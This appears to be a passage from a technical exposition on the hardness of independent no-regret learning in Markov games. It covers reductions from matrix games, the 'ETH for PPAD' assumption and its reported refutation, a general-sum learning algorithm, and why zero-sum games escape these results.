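The proof of the first result turns a matrix game into a stochastic game that repeats it H times, with a state that records an earlier pair of actions. If an algorithm produced T episodes with low regret for both players, then in at least one episode, step and state, their action probabilities would have to be close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game. A program could find them by checking every combination of episode, step and state.

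This is because a player can work out during an episode which of the T policies its opponent is using. Suppose the game is 20 rounds of matching pennies and the opponent shows only heads in half of the episodes and only tails in the rest. A policy that ignores the history earns 10 on average, while a policy that matches the opponent's first move in every later round earns 19.5. Low regret is therefore possible only if most of the opponent's policies leave little to exploit even after the player recognises them.

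Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, extended the two-player result to discounted games. With a fixed discount factor, only about log n rounds of a game of size n matter, and in so few rounds the reduction can recover only a rough equilibrium of the matrix game. Known algorithms find rough equilibria in slightly more than polynomial time, so assuming PPAD ≠ P isn't enough. The proof instead assumes "ETH for PPAD", the hypothesis that EndOfALine, a standard PPAD problem, takes time exponential in its size.

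That hypothesis, as they state it, is no longer tenable. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published another refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Each gives an algorithm that solves the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Such an algorithm also solves EndOfALine in less than exponential time, because a small circuit can check a solution to EndOfALine and a 3-SAT formula of proportional size can express that check. The theorem therefore no longer establishes its conclusion, although the conclusion may still be true. A polynomial-time algorithm for the game problem would solve EndOfALine in roughly 2^(√m) time, so assuming that EndOfALine takes much longer than that would be enough to restore the conclusion.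 The main results of Foster and colleagues don't rely on the refuted hypothesis.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also give an algorithm that works in any general-sum game, including zero-sum ones. Players learn more slowly at earlier steps of an episode, so the distribution of states at later steps changes gradually. When all players use the algorithm and see the exact expected payoffs of their actions after each episode, their average external regret after T episodes is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). Ignoring constants, reducing this average to 0.1 takes about 200,000 episodes when H = 5 and 2 × 10²⁰ when H = 20.

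### Why zero-sum games escape these results

The reductions start from a matrix game whose equilibrium is hard to find. If the matrix game is zero-sum, a linear program finds its equilibrium in polynomial time, so the reductions don't establish hardness. In a known episodic zero-sum game, backward induction also finds a Nash equilibrium efficiently. If both players play it in every episode, neither has any external regret. The number of samples in the third result is exponential in the number of players, which here is always two.

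In an unknown episodic zero-sum game, two independent players can both achieve sublinear external regret, which known results rule out for general-sum games. Suppose both run V-learning for about K^(2/3) episodes and then play the mixtures it produces. In a general-sum game, they would need shared random bits to draw matching parts of a mixture, but in a zero-sum game they can draw their parts separately. Let v be the learner's average payoff under the joint mixture, and suppose neither player can gain more than ε by deviating from it. Then no policy earns the learner more than v + ε against the opponent's part alone, and the learner's part alone earns at least v − ε against every opponent policy. So when the players draw separately, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating. Since ε is of order K^(−1/3) after the first phase, each player's external regret over K episodes is of order K^(2/3),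 with factors polynomial in S, A, B and H.

This works only if both players follow the plan. If the opponent withholds a damaging action until the learner has committed to its mixed strategy, regret again grows in proportion to K.
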